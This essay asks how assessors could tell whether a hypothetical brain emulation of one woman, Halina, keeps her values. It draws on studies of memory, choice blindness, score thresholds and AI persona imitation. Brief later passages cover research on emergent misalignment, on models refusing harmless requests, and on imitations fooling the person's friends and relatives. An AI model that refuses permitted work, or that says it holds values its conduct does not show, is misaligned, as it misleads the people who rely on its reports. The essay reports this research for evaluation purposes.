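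In *Recalling Self-Disruptive Events and Maintaining Self-Continuity in Adulthood*, Liao and Bluck (2023) asked 97 students and 88 adults aged 61 to 92 to describe two recent events that had disrupted their sense of who they were, and two ordinary ones. Both groups said more about how they had stayed the same when they described the disruptive events than the ordinary ones. The older adults described less change than the students did, and more often connected the disruptive events to other events in their lives.

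People commonly explain a change in themselves in two ways, according to research that Liao and Bluck summarize. They may say that an event made them different, as when caring for a sick relative makes someone stronger, or that it revealed a trait they already had, as when someone discovers that she is brave. An assessor would find it harder to recognize a change in the second kind of story, because the narrator presents a new value as an old one.

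Suppose Halina's emulation gives this account:

> I was 23 when a man drowned on my shift. For two years I couldn't work near water. Then I joined the lifeboat crew and went out with them for 37 years. I turned down a good job to stay, and for a long time I was proud of that. I see now that I was trying to make up for the man's death, which nobody had asked me to do. The crew are adults and they chose the risk. For me, growing up meant learning to let them do the work without me.

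Every event agrees with her record, but the loyalty has gone.

| | Halina's record | Emulation's retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Events | The drowning, two years away, the lifeboat, the refused job | The same |
| Why she kept going out | She had become someone who turns up | She felt guilty |
| Redemption | Yes | Probably yes, because guilt leads to wisdom |
| Meaning-making (0–3) | 3 | 3 |
| What she owes the crew | A great deal | Nothing |

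The two accounts could get the same scores for event overlap, redemption and meaning-making. A reader who knew only the retelling might well admire the speaker.

If a fault in the scan or the model had removed the loyalty and left the memories, the emulation would remember going out every winter for decades but no longer feel any reason to. Guilt would be a natural explanation for having gone, and the emulation could sincerely believe it. Halina herself might have come to the same view at 72, and her husband might have been relieved. The account alone doesn't show whether she has matured or the emulation is damaged.

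### Defending choices one never made

People can also explain choices they never made, a phenomenon psychologists call choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment, in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces in each of 15 trials. In three of the trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

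Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They gave 160 people in a park a questionnaire on a clipboard, with 12 statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). When participants turned the page, a slip of paper stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to agree that it should be permitted. The experimenters then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them.

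Participants noticed 47% of the reversals, including those they mentioned suspecting only afterwards. Most participants (69%) missed at least one, and many argued clearly for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when they had marked a strong opinion, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than others.

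Studies of other altered answers report similar rates. *Self-delivered misinformation* found that participants corrected 61% of the changes, and *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* found that participants detected 40.5%.

These figures may exaggerate choice blindness. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues asked 41 people to choose between photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at once. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which pairs had been swapped, participants identified 84% of them, with few false guesses. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't report at the time.

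Ten participants had not mentioned any of the swaps. Nine of them thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight had given reasons for them anyway. Hall's participants may also have noticed more than they admitted, although a photograph is easier to remember than the exact wording of a moral principle. If they did, that would hardly be more reassuring to an assessor, because it would mean that people can give reasons for a choice they know they didn't make.

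A reversed survey answer is also very different from a reversed commitment. Few of Hall's participants had probably built their lives around the statements they rated. If someone told Halina that she had always meant to leave the crew, she would surely object. The reversals also don't necessarily change what people do later. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in how Argentine participants intended to vote after they had defended altered political answers, though an earlier Swedish experiment did find a change. The Argentine participants were also less confident about altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration.

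In these experiments, the participant's own opinion presumably still exists and may cause some unease. But if a fault had changed the emulation's values, it might have no earlier attitude left to conflict with the new one, so it could be entirely confident.

The experiments show that people can produce good reasons on demand, so an assessor should ask the emulation for its own answers before reading it Halina's recorded ones. If it heard hers first and was asked to explain them, it might do so well without agreeing with any of them.

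### When the earlier account survives

A defender of life-story records could reply that when people explain a change in their values, the change is at least visible. The participant with burn-out openly admitted having cared more about money before. Hall and colleagues had kept the original statements, so they could tell that someone was defending the opposite view. Halina's record could likewise be compared with the emulation's account of growing up. It would show that she still considered herself bound to the crew when she gave the interview, whatever the emulation now says about guilt.

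This reply seems right for any commitment that the record states clearly, even if the emulation says that Halina had secretly held its new value all along. The assessor can also check the timing. Suppose Halina gave her last interview a month before the scan, and the emulation gives its account in its first week. If it says that it gradually outgrew the lifeboat in its fifties, the record contradicts it. If it says that it changed its mind since the scan, the assessor should find out what happened in those few days before calling the change maturity. This check would be much weaker after the emulation had run for ten years, because it would have had time to change for ordinary reasons.

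The record would not help with a commitment that Halina never mentioned, or with an emulation in K.R.'s position. If the emulation repeated Halina's description of herself but behaved differently, its retelling would match the record, however carefully the two were compared. K.R.'s daughter and caregiver knew that K.R. had changed because they saw how she behaved.

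## How could an emulation's retelling be scored against the record?

Nobody has scored an emulation's retelling against a pre-upload record, because nobody has emulated a human brain. The whole comparison could be tried on living people now, but nobody seems to have done it. The procedure proposed below combines methods from memory research, life-story research and medicine. It would not detect an emulation in K.R.'s position, so Halina's family would still need to watch how the emulation acts.

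### Collecting the accounts

Before the scan, Halina gives five interviews, each to a new interviewer. Every interview starts with a free narrative, and the interviewer asks questions only afterwards, because every specific question reveals some information. *Specifying a Causal Role for Angular Gyrus in Autobiographical Memory* used this order for single memories. Participants described an event without interruption until they reached a natural end. If they had said little, the experimenter asked a general question, such as whether they could remember anything else, and then went on to six specific questions.

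The interviews should be months apart, because people's stories vary less the more often they tell them. In Nadel, Campbell and Ryan (2007), *Autobiographical Memory Retrieval and Hippocampal Activation as a Function of Repetition*, 12 people aged 40 to 63 described the same past events once a week for a month. They repeated 72% of the first session's details in the second session, and 87% of the fourth session's details in the fifth. Their accounts also grew longer over the first three sessions. Halina's age is unlikely to prevent this, since *The semantic structure of events consistently influences episodic memory recall over time* found that recalling videos repeatedly helped older adults as much as younger ones.

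Two readers then list her commitments from the transcripts. For each one, they record her reason for it, what she said it required her to give up, and the limits she put on it. Halina corrects the list while she still can and marks the commitments whose loss would mean, to her, that the upload had failed. Before meeting the emulation, the assessors write down which results they would treat as a failure, because if they met it first and liked it, they might find reasons to excuse poor results.

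Interviewers who haven't read the record give the emulation the same tasks as soon as possible after it starts running. For events it leaves out, they can use graded prompts like those in *Fade In, Fade Out* (Wardell, Jameson and colleagues, 2023), a study of 178 students. The students titled and dated several recent events and wrote one sentence about what made each distinctive. Ten weeks later they saw the title and date, then the sentence if they still couldn't remember the event. Even with both cues, they could not remember 16 of about 500 events, so an emulation might also fail a few prompts even if nothing is wrong with it.

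Coders then receive all the transcripts in random order, without knowing which came from Halina and which from the emulation. The emulation will probably mention having been uploaded, so an editor who does no coding first has to remove such remarks, along with ages and dates. Afterwards the coders guess which transcripts were the emulation's. If they guess much better than chance, they may have found damage in those transcripts because they were looking for it.

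The pile should also include other people's stories as decoys. Scoring a stranger's story against Halina's record shows how much agreement arises by chance. Interviews with living volunteers, held at the same intervals but with no upload, show what coders report when nothing has gone wrong. If coders found an abandoned commitment in 3 of 20 volunteers, finding one in Halina's emulation would be less alarming.

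### Event overlap, and why it can be too high

Coders can count which events reappear in the retelling, and they can also compare the individual details of an important event, such as the drowning. Wardell and colleagues used five codes for comparing details, shown here with invented examples.

| Code | Halina's record | Emulation's retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | I swapped my night shift to go to a wedding | I'd swapped my night shift because of a wedding |
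| Reminiscent | I was ashamed to face his wife | I felt awkward around his widow |
| Contradictory | It was a calm night | It was blowing a gale |
| New | – | My mother drove me home |
| Omitted | The wedding band played until two | – |

Two trained coders agreed closely on these codes (an intraclass correlation of 0.94). On average, only 43% of the details in the students' second accounts were consistent with their first. Contradictions were rare, and most mismatches were details the students added or left out. Two of the second accounts had no consistent details, although the researchers confirmed that the students had described the same event both times. Several contradictions between the emulation's account of the drowning and Halina's would therefore be more suspicious than additions and omissions, which are common in ordinary retellings.

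Differences in method account for some of the gap between the 43% in this study and the 72% in Nadel's. Wardell and colleagues divided the number of matching details by the number in the later account, while Nadel and colleagues divided by the number in the earlier one, so the same pair of accounts could give two different figures. The students also waited ten weeks instead of one and described everyday events instead of old, well-established memories, and their coders accepted only nearly exact matches.

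But neither study found people repeating themselves almost completely. Even after five tellings in a month, Nadel's participants left out 13% of what they had said the week before. Köber and Habermas, whose 20-year-olds left out two fifths of their life stories after two weeks, argue that keeping exactly the same events in a life story over a long period would indicate an overly rigid and maladaptive identity. An emulation that reproduced 95% of Halina's details, often in her own sentences, would therefore be strange. It might have had access to the transcripts. Its makers might have fitted the model to recordings of the interviews, so that it reproduced those and little else. Or Halina might have told the story at so many fundraising dinners that she always told it the same way.

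Comparing Halina's own interviews with each other would help to separate these explanations. Five interviews make ten pairs, each with its own overlap. If those overlaps range from 50% to 70%, her family should hope for something in that range from the emulation, and 95% would need as much explaining as 20%. If her pairs are already at 90%, a high overlap from the emulation would be normal for her.

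Decoys deal with the opposite problem, that overlap on common milestones means very little. Suppose strangers' stories match 15% of the events in her record, her own interviews match each other at 60%, and the emulation matches at 51%. The emulation has then covered

(51 − 15) / (60 − 15) = 0.80

of the distance from a stranger to Halina herself.

Wardell and colleagues also asked the students whether they pictured each event through their own eyes or watched themselves from outside. The more this had changed after ten weeks, the less consistent their accounts were. Changes in how much they watched from outside were linked in particular to less consistent descriptions of their thoughts and feelings. An emulation that has just learned what it is might well start to picture Halina's life from outside. If so, its descriptions of her feelings could differ from hers even if the scan had no faults.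 The effects were small, though, and the study doesn't show that the change of viewpoint caused the inconsistency.

### How far does a theme score have to move?

Doctors face a similar difficulty when a patient's score on a pain questionnaire improves by a few points between visits and they have to decide whether the patient is better or the score has just wobbled. *Structural and Psychometric Properties of Neck Pain Questionnaires Through Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* gives two formulas for this. The standard error of measurement estimates how far a single score typically lies from the person's true level:

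measurement error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

The minimal detectable change is the smallest difference between two scores that error alone would rarely produce:

threshold = 1.96 × √2 × measurement error

The √2 accounts for error in both scores, and the 1.96 sets the threshold so that two scores from an unchanged person would differ by more than it only 5% of the time.

Kemper and colleagues report that communion scores in the German MainLife stories averaged 17.5, with a standard deviation of 13.1 and a correlation of 0.66 between tellings two weeks apart. The measurement error is 13.1 × √0.34, or about 7.6 points, and the threshold is 1.96 × √2 × 7.6, or about 21 points.

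This is more than the average score. Suppose Halina scored 17.5 before the scan and her emulation scored zero, having told its whole life without one moment of love, friendship, care or belonging. Her family would surely notice, but the difference would still be within measurement error. The same calculation with Kemper's figures for agency also gives a threshold of 21 points, against an average of 12. For unfulfilled agency and unfulfilled communion, the threshold is about 15, against averages of about 6. With one interview before the scan and one after, then, even the complete loss of one of these themes could not be established for a person with average scores.

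Averaging several interviews reduces the error. With the same number on each side, the threshold shrinks by the square root of that number.

| Interviews on each side | Threshold (points) | Fall that would pass it four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 | 30.3 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 21.4 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 9.6 |

The last column is needed because the threshold only limits false alarms. If the emulation's true score had fallen by exactly the threshold, random error would make the observed fall too small about half the time, and the assessors would miss the change. For a four-in-five chance of catching it, the true fall has to be about 1.43 times the threshold. With five interviews on each side, the emulation would have to lose more than three quarters of an average person's communion to give the assessors that chance.

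All these figures rest on assumptions that could easily be wrong for Halina. The standard deviation comes from people aged 8 to 77, and the correlation from 105 people aged about 8 to 20. If adults of her age had a two-week correlation of 0.85 and the same spread of scores, the threshold for single interviews would be about 14 points. The formula also treats the correlation as an ordinary one, although it is a rank correlation. The MainLife stories lasted only 15 to 20 minutes, so longer interviews might contain less error.

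The formula also assumes that everyone's scores vary equally and that errors follow a bell curve. Communion scores can't fall below zero, and with a standard deviation three quarters the size of the average, many must be near the bottom. Someone who rarely mentions other people probably has a steadier score than someone who mentions them often. Halina's own five scores would give only a rough estimate of how much she varies. Her true spread could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the spread the assessors observe.

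Averaging works only if the errors are independent. If Halina gave all five interviews in the month after a funeral, her mood could push every score in the same direction, and the average would be no closer to the truth. Remembering what she said last time would also make her scores depend on each other. *Reliability of the quality of life-aged care consumers (QOL-ACC) and EQ-5D-5L* notes that this kind of reliability analysis assumes people neither remember their earlier answers nor really change between the two occasions.

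Real change becomes the larger difficulty when years pass between the record and the retelling. Over eight years, living people's communion scores correlate at only 0.41. By the same arithmetic, about 14% of living people would differ from their earlier selves by more than 21 points after eight years. With five interviews on each side and the stricter threshold of 9.5 points, the figure would rise to more than a third, because more interviews also detect more of the changes that would have happened anyway. *The reliability of repeated TMS measures in older adults and in patients*, which applies the same threshold to brain stimulation, warns that a "real change" need not be a meaningful one. The comparison will therefore be easiest to interpret if Halina gives her last interview shortly before the scan and the emulation gives its first shortly after. If this isn't possible, the assessors need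 volunteers whose interviews are the same number of years apart.

An assessor who tests several themes will also get more false alarms. If four independent themes each carry a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

### Judging one commitment at a time

To find out whom Halina's emulation is loyal to, the coders need the list of commitments that Halina approved, because theme scores can't show loyalties, however many interviews go into them. The coders look for each commitment in all the emulation's interviews and choose one of four verdicts for it. The quotations in the table are invented.

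| Verdict | What the coders find | What the emulation might say about the lifeboat crew |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The same people still have the same claim | I'd go out for any of them, even the two I can't stand |
| Absent | No sign of the tie, even after prompts | I remember their names, but I don't have much to say about them |
| Reinterpreted | The claim still holds, for another reason | It was never about the man who drowned. The town needs a boat |
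| Reversed | The emulation rejects the claim | They chose the risk, and I owe them nothing |

The emulation that said growing up meant letting the crew manage without it would get "reversed", because it no longer accepts that the crew have a claim on it. Coders should settle whether that claim remains before they consider the emulation's reasons, or its new interpretation of the past might lead them to choose "reinterpreted". They should also read what Halina said about her own reasons. In her invented answers to the questions about commitments, she said that she would probably go out these days even if the man had never drowned, so an emulation that no longer gave him as its reason would have gone only a little further than she already had.

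Coders should not score a commitment as "absent" only because the emulation leaves it out of the free narrative, since living people leave out so much. The interviewer should first ask an open question about work, then mention the lifeboat, and only then ask about the crew. If the emulation speaks warmly of the crew once the lifeboat is mentioned, the commitment is present, though the coders should record how much prompting it needed.

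Some changes will not fit the four verdicts. For example, the emulation might stand by everyone on the crew except the two people Halina disliked. The tie to the crew would remain, perhaps for the same reason, but Halina's commitment was more than friendship because it included people she disliked. Coders should therefore record whom the commitment covers and where its limits lie, as well as a verdict.

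The list would also miss new commitments. If the emulation had become devoted to the company that runs it, every commitment on Halina's list could still get the verdict "kept". After working through her list, the coders should make a second one from the emulation's interviews and look for those commitments in the record. A new commitment isn't necessarily a fault, since people acquire them throughout their lives, but one that appeared in the first week and benefited the company would need investigating.

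A single case provides too few judgments to show whether the coders are reliable. If Halina's list has eight commitments, each disagreement lowers the coders' agreement by 12.5 percentage points. Twenty living volunteers with eight commitments each would provide 160 judgments, enough to find out which verdicts the coders confuse. The volunteers would also show how often an ordinary person drops or reinterprets a commitment between interviews.

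The assessors shouldn't average the verdicts, because an emulation that kept seven of eight commitments could still have lost Halina's commitment to the crew. The marks she made on her list before the scan are a better guide to how much each loss matters.

If the three scores disagree, the verdicts on commitments should generally count most, because only they are about values. However, nobody has tried these four verdicts on anyone, whereas agreement between coders has been measured for Wardell's codes and the communion score. A family that receives a verdict of "reversed" should ask to see the passages behind it.

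### Interviewing one emulation many times

An emulation could make some of this easier, because its operators could save its complete state, interview it, and then restart it from the saved state for a second interviewer. The restarted emulation wouldn't remember the first interview, so it couldn't improve with practice or try to match its earlier answers. It also wouldn't have changed between interviews, whereas memory and real change complicate every reliability study of living people.

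With unequal numbers of interviews, the threshold for communion is:

threshold = 1.96 × 7.6 × √(1/number in the record + 1/number with the emulation)

If the operators could run unlimited interviews, the second fraction would shrink towards zero, leaving only the error in Halina's record.

| Interviews in the record | Interviews with the emulation | Threshold (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unlimited | 10.6 |
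| 3 | 3 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 15 | 9.5 |
| 3 | Unlimited | 8.6 |

In principle, three interviews before the scan would be enough, because three from Halina and fifteen from the emulation give the same threshold as five from each. With only two from Halina, the threshold would never fall below 10, however often the operators restarted the emulation. Nobody can add to the record after a destructive scan, so an extra interview with Halina beforehand is worth more than any number of extra runs.

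In practice the gain would be smaller, because runs from one saved state are not independent. If the emulation was frightened when the operators saved it, every restarted copy begins frightened. Suppose half of the error variance in a communion score comes from someone's state that day, and half from what happens during the interview. Unlimited runs from one saved state would remove only the second half, so with three recorded interviews the threshold would be about 13.7 points instead of 8.6. If the software, starting state, questions and their timing were all identical and there was no random element, every run would produce the same interview, and extra runs would add no information.

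The first saved state could be especially unrepresentative. The scan would not capture the activity in Halina's brain, so the builders would presumably have to choose the starting activity, and every run from that state would share the effects of their choice.

The operators could reduce the problem by saving the emulation on several different days and running a few interviews from each saved state. The original run would continue without being interviewed, so it still wouldn't practise. But it would keep having new experiences, and after a few months some of the differences from Halina's record would be due to ordinary change.

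Restarting an emulation also raises questions of consent and welfare. If emulations can suffer, each run might be someone who wakes up, describes the worst night of her life to a stranger, and then stops. Halina could agree to this before the scan, but she may not be able to agree on behalf of whoever wakes up. The operators could ask each run for permission, but only after starting it. If a run refused, they could keep restarting the emulation until one agreed, which would make the permission worthless.

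At the least, the operators should fix the number of runs beforehand, let any run refuse, and count the refusals as part of the result. They should leave the most painful scenes out of most interviews. They also have little reason to do very many runs. With three interviews in the record, going from 15 runs to 100 would lower the threshold only from 9.5 points to 8.8, even if the runs were fully independent.

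### Picking Halina out of a line-up

In line-up matching, a judge who has never met Halina reads one of the emulation's retellings and five pre-upload records, one of them hers, and tries to pick the one that belongs with the retelling. Guessing would succeed one time in five, so over 20 line-ups it would produce about 4 correct choices on average, and 8 or more only about 3% of the time. The line-ups would need different judges and decoys, and preferably different retellings, because 20 judges reading the same texts could all follow the same misleading clue.

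*Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) used this method on life stories that language models had written from the questionnaire scores of 290 real people. The judges, also language models, had to match each story to the right personality description in a line-up with four others, drawn at random from the other participants. One model had first removed all biographical details from the descriptions, and another had checked that none remained. Two of the judges chose correctly about 79% of the time, while the model that had removed the details scored 95%, probably because it recognized its own work. Whoever prepares a line-up should therefore not also judge it.

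Preparing Halina's texts would take much more editing. A judge could match them by the ferries, the lifeboat and the name of the town, without thinking about her character, unless an editor removed those details. But her loyalty is to a lifeboat crew, so changing "the crew" to "some colleagues" would remove part of what the family wants to check.

A correct choice also shows only that the retelling resembles Halina's record more than it resembles the other four. Judges would pick her record even for the emulation that said it owed the crew nothing, because nobody else in the line-up had a man drown on a shift they had swapped. The method tests whether she is recognizable, and a person can still be recognizable after her values have changed. Relatives of people with dementia could probably pick out the right life story too. Letting judges answer "none of these" would help a little, since they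 could then reject a poor match, but they would still be judging resemblance.

The test is harder when the decoys resemble the subject. Strangers of different ages and occupations are easy to rule out, but a sibling is much harder. A sister two years younger than Halina would have had the same parents, house and school, would remember many of the same events, and might share her turns of phrase and moral views. A judge who can tell their records apart must be using something more particular to Halina than her background. If judges succeed with strangers but do no better than chance with the sisters, they were probably relying on details of Halina's family and town when they succeeded. Using a sister as a decoy requires her to give several interviews and let strangers read them, and some people have no siblings or none who would agree.

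Editors could make closer decoys from Halina's own record. They might prepare five versions of it, one of them true, that differ in a single commitment, so that in one she goes out for the crew, in another for the town, and in a third only because she enjoys it. The judge would then choose the version that best fits the retelling. All five would describe the same events, so the judge would have to rely on what Halina cared about rather than on recognizing her life. Nobody has tried this. Judges might spot the altered passages by their style, so an editor could rewrite the same passages in every version, including the true one, and check before the test that judges who haven't seen the retelling can't tell which version is genuine.

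## Could a system that had read the interviews imitate the person?

Halina's emulation might describe the drowning much as she did before the scan for any of these reasons:

- It remembers her life, including that night and what it meant to her.
- It remembers the interviews and repeats what she told the interviewer.
- Its builder used the transcripts as a target and adjusted the model until its answers matched them.

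Her family wants evidence that it remembers her life. Remembering an interview or copying a transcript could produce the same words.

A builder could use the transcripts without meaning to cheat. A scan leaves many of the model's parameters undetermined, so the builder has to adjust them to fit other data, and hours of the person talking would be an obvious choice. A company that charged only for successful uploads would also have a financial motive to cheat by doing this.

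Memory of the interviews is harder to deal with, because a perfect emulation would also remember them. Remembering them is even a good sign, since the memory is Halina's own. But the emulation could remember saying "I'd go out for any of them" and no longer want to.

Assessors can tell these cases apart only by asking about things that the transcripts don't contain.

| Question | Remembers her life | Remembers only the interviews | Fitted to the transcripts |
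|---|---|---|---|
| Why did you swap your shift? (in the record) | For a wedding | For a wedding | For a wedding |
| What was the interview room like? (not in the record) | Probably knows | Probably knows | Guesses |
| Who drove you home from the wedding? (never discussed) | May know | Doesn't know | Guesses |

Real cases would be less clear-cut, because the emulation could remember some parts of Halina's life while its builder had used the transcripts to fill in the rest.

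### Life stories that nobody lived

Language models can already write a life story that expresses a particular personality. Wigler and colleagues, whose line-up test was described earlier, started with 290 real people who had completed a 60-item questionnaire on six broad traits and other scales, such as ones for trust and social anxiety. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's answers, a few biographical facts and a note on their appearance into a description of about 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 then played that person in a 24-question version of McAdams's interview and produced about 8,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the story and rated its narrator on the same 60 items.

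These ratings correlated with the real people's trait scores at 0.75 on average, from 0.68 for conscientiousness to 0.83 for extraversion. In another study, people completed a longer version of the questionnaire twice, 13 days apart, and their two sets of scores correlated at about 0.89. The models' average correlation was about 85% of that. The result hardly depended on which model wrote the stories. Across ten models, the average correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.74.

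A search of 2.3 million words found no sentence in the models' stories that closely copied a questionnaire item. In the line-ups, other models matched most of the stories to the right personality descriptions.

So a long, coherent life story with a consistent personality is not evidence that anyone lived that life. Even if trait scores from the emulation's retelling matched Halina's almost perfectly, her family would learn very little from the match.

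The experiment doesn't show that a model could pass as Halina to people who know her. Most events in the stories were invented, and any relative would have noticed. The scores covered traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, which don't show whether a narrator is loyal to a crew, a brother or nobody. Models also did all the writing, rating and matching. But someone building an imitation from Halina's transcripts would have much better material than Wigler's models had, including the drowning, the names of the crew and her own phrases.

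Two of the results might help assessors recognize an imitation. The first is that the machine-written stories showed personality more plainly than real ones do. When Oltmanns and colleagues predicted traits from real life-story interviews, the correlation was only a little above 0.40. Real people spend much of an interview on things with no clear connection to their traits. If the emulation's retelling expressed Halina's personality throughout and her own interviews did not, that would be a reason for suspicion, though a weak one, because the two studies used different questionnaires and methods.

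The other clue is the personality that language models show when they aren't assigned one. Three models that answered the questionnaire as themselves scored 5 out of 5 for honesty and humility (the human average was 3.4), about 5 for conscientiousness (3.7), and between 1.0 and 1.3 for emotionality (3.3). If a retelling differed from the record mainly by making its narrator more upright, more diligent and calmer, a language model might have produced it. This clue would be less useful for Halina, who was already punctual and slow to anger, than for somebody vain and disorganized.

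### Friends and strangers as judges

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, tested AI imitations of 12 people on 114 judges who knew them. After each three-minute text chat, the judge decided whether they had been talking to the person or to an AI. The most convincing imitations used a small model trained on the person's messages and connected to a searchable store of their memories. Judges took these imitations for the person in 44% of chats, and they accepted the real person in only 71%.

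Some of the judges fooled by an imitation were relatives. Being close to the person didn't reliably help, though frequently texting them did. Imitations usually failed when a judge asked about current events, such as the latest Super Bowl halftime show, or about conditions wherever the person was supposed to be. These questions would not help Halina's family, because an emulation that had just started running would know as little about today's weather at the harbour as an imitation would.

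Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages in *Individual Turing Test*. Five strangers and seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the volunteer's real answers to questions alongside five imitations. The friends put the real answer first most often, while the strangers often preferred an imitation. The researchers excluded close relatives as judges.

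Training a model on the messages mostly improved its style, while letting it look up old messages mostly improved its opinions. A builder might therefore make a model that sounds like Halina without agreeing with her, or the reverse. People notice the difference in imitations of themselves. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants judged personas that a language model had built from their survey answers or their chats. One commented, "that's what I believe, but I wouldn't say it that way". Survey-based personas followed the logic of people's values but lacked details from their lives. Chat-based personas picked up details such as a fear of heights, which made their answers feel personal. An assessor should be wary of that feeling, because a model can easily copy such details from a transcript.

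Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) came closest to a test with a pre-upload record in *Who are you?*. They gave a language model 434,085 messages to and from the paper's lead author, his personality scores, and a 2,400-word autobiography covering his values and formative experiences. Twenty friends who had known him for 2 to 13 years each chatted with both him and the model for up to ten minutes, without knowing that either was an AI. They picked the real man in 13 of 20 games. Guessing would give about 10, and with so few games the true rate could plausibly be between 43% and 82%. The experiment doesn't show that his friends couldn't tell him from the model, but it gives little reason to trust a ten-minute chat to tell them apart.

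The rules also made imitation easier. Friends had to discuss set problems, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The researchers barred personal questions, such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", because they would have made the game trivial. Halina's family could ask such questions freely.

The judges thought little about values, which is more worrying. In a separate round of games between groups of friends, with no AI involved, people mostly identified each other by word choice, typing habits, and signs of diligence or sociability, and rarely mentioned values or preferences. One friend in the later experiment came close by noticing that the imitation ignored an insult the real man would have objected to.

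All three teams used models that were small or outdated by late 2026, so an imitation built on a current model would probably do better. Nobody seems to have tested an imitation with relatives who could ask it whatever they wanted.

### Sounding right and acting right

An imitation that talks like Halina might not behave like her. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told 12 language models to be agreeable, then measured how the models described themselves and how they behaved. To measure behavior, the researchers asked for an answer to a moral dilemma, then asked again after mentioning that the user disagreed. Studies suggest that agreeable people give in more.

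The researchers then checked how well they could tell from each measure which models had received the instruction. The coefficient was 3.95 for self-described agreeableness, but for giving way it was 0.03, which is no detectable effect. With another style of instruction, the effect on conduct reached about 0.3, still far below the effect on self-description. Telling models to be self-controlled also changed how they described themselves but not how much they risked in a card game. Han and colleagues call this mismatch a personality illusion.

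Wigler and colleagues reply that the illusion may arise because instructions of a sentence or a few adjectives give a model too little information. They cite other studies in which long, detailed backstories produced more faithful personas. They also point out that even in people, traits correlate with behavior in such tasks at only about 0.10 to 0.20, so such a test could easily miss a real effect.

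These objections are reasonable, and they apply with some force here because two hours of interviews are about as rich an instruction as anyone could write. But Wigler's own experiment doesn't settle the matter, since it measured what richly instructed models wrote, not what they did. It came closest to measuring conduct when it compared the machine-written stories with short recorded conversations by 248 of the real people. Raters scored both for ten features, such as warmth and agency. The average correlation was 0.18, so the stories accounted for about 3% of the differences between people in conversation. The researchers count nine of the ten correlations as significant, but by their own figures only five meet the strict threshold they set.

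More detailed personas have also behaved inconsistently. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, gave three models personas that specified age, education, politics, personality and more. They asked each model which kinds of people would entrust more money to a partner in a game, then had it play the game as those people. The models' play often didn't match their predictions, and their forecasts of a single persona's moves tended to be less accurate for later rounds. Explaining the rules before asking for the predictions did not help.

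Language models also show a gap between speech and conduct when they aren't playing a persona. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote a questionnaire about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated at only 0.09 with human ratings of their behavior. On one of the five scales, the self-descriptions agreed much better with ratings by other language models than with ratings by people. A family should therefore be cautious about using one language model to judge whether another is an imitation.

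Training can also change a system's speech and conduct by different amounts. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) examined models that behaved badly in many areas after training on a narrow subject. Whether they described themselves accurately depended on the subject of the training. If a builder trained part of an emulation on Halina's transcripts, its account of its values might move closer to hers while its choices did not change.

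People also act in ways that don't match the values they declare, so such a gap in a system does not prove that it is imitating someone. Halina's own conduct would sometimes have surprised a reader of her interviews. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that people and models declared on a questionnaire with the actions they chose in everyday scenarios. The correlation was 0.4 for people and 0.3 for models. The models were less consistent when asked to act as someone who held a value than when asked only which action fitted it, but the largest drop was 6.6%.

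If the scan worked, the emulation's speech and choices would come from the same reconstructed brain, not from a language model with a persona. The experiments are relevant to the suspicion that the scan failed and the fluent speech comes from the transcripts. In that case, the emulation would probably seem most like Halina in an interview and least like her when it had to do something.

### Sealed interviews

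An independent custodian could choose two of Halina's five interviews at random and keep them from the builder. If the emulation later repeated 55% of the events in the open interviews and 50% of those in the sealed ones, there would be no sign that the builder had used the transcripts. If it repeated only 20% of the events in the sealed interviews, the gap would suggest that the builder had used the open ones. The choice has to be random and made after the last interview, so that the sealed interviews don't differ from the others in a way that would explain the gap.

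Much of a sealed interview also appears in the open ones, though. If any two of Halina's interviews share 60% of their events, the open interviews already contain at least 60% of the events in each sealed one. The assessors should count only what she said in the sealed interviews and nowhere else, which may not be much.

A perfect seal would keep the interviews from the builder, but the scan would still contain Halina's memories of giving them. An emulation that matched the interviews might be remembering her life, or it might be remembering telling a stranger about her life in March. The interviews would also have to stay sealed until the emulation was built, possibly for decades. Once the assessors had compared them with the emulation's retelling, a builder could train the next version on them.

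### Questions nobody asked her

To rule out memory of the interviews, assessors need questions that Halina never answered in them. Her brother-in-law might remember that the car broke down on the way to the wedding, or the ferry company's files might show who trained her. If such facts weren't in any other material the builder had, an emulation that knew them must have learned them from her life. That condition is hard to meet. Shi's imitations could draw on up to 11 years of messages, and a builder with Halina's e-mails might know about the car.

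Wrong answers would mean less than right ones. The living Halina would have forgotten many such details, and she might be mistaken about others.

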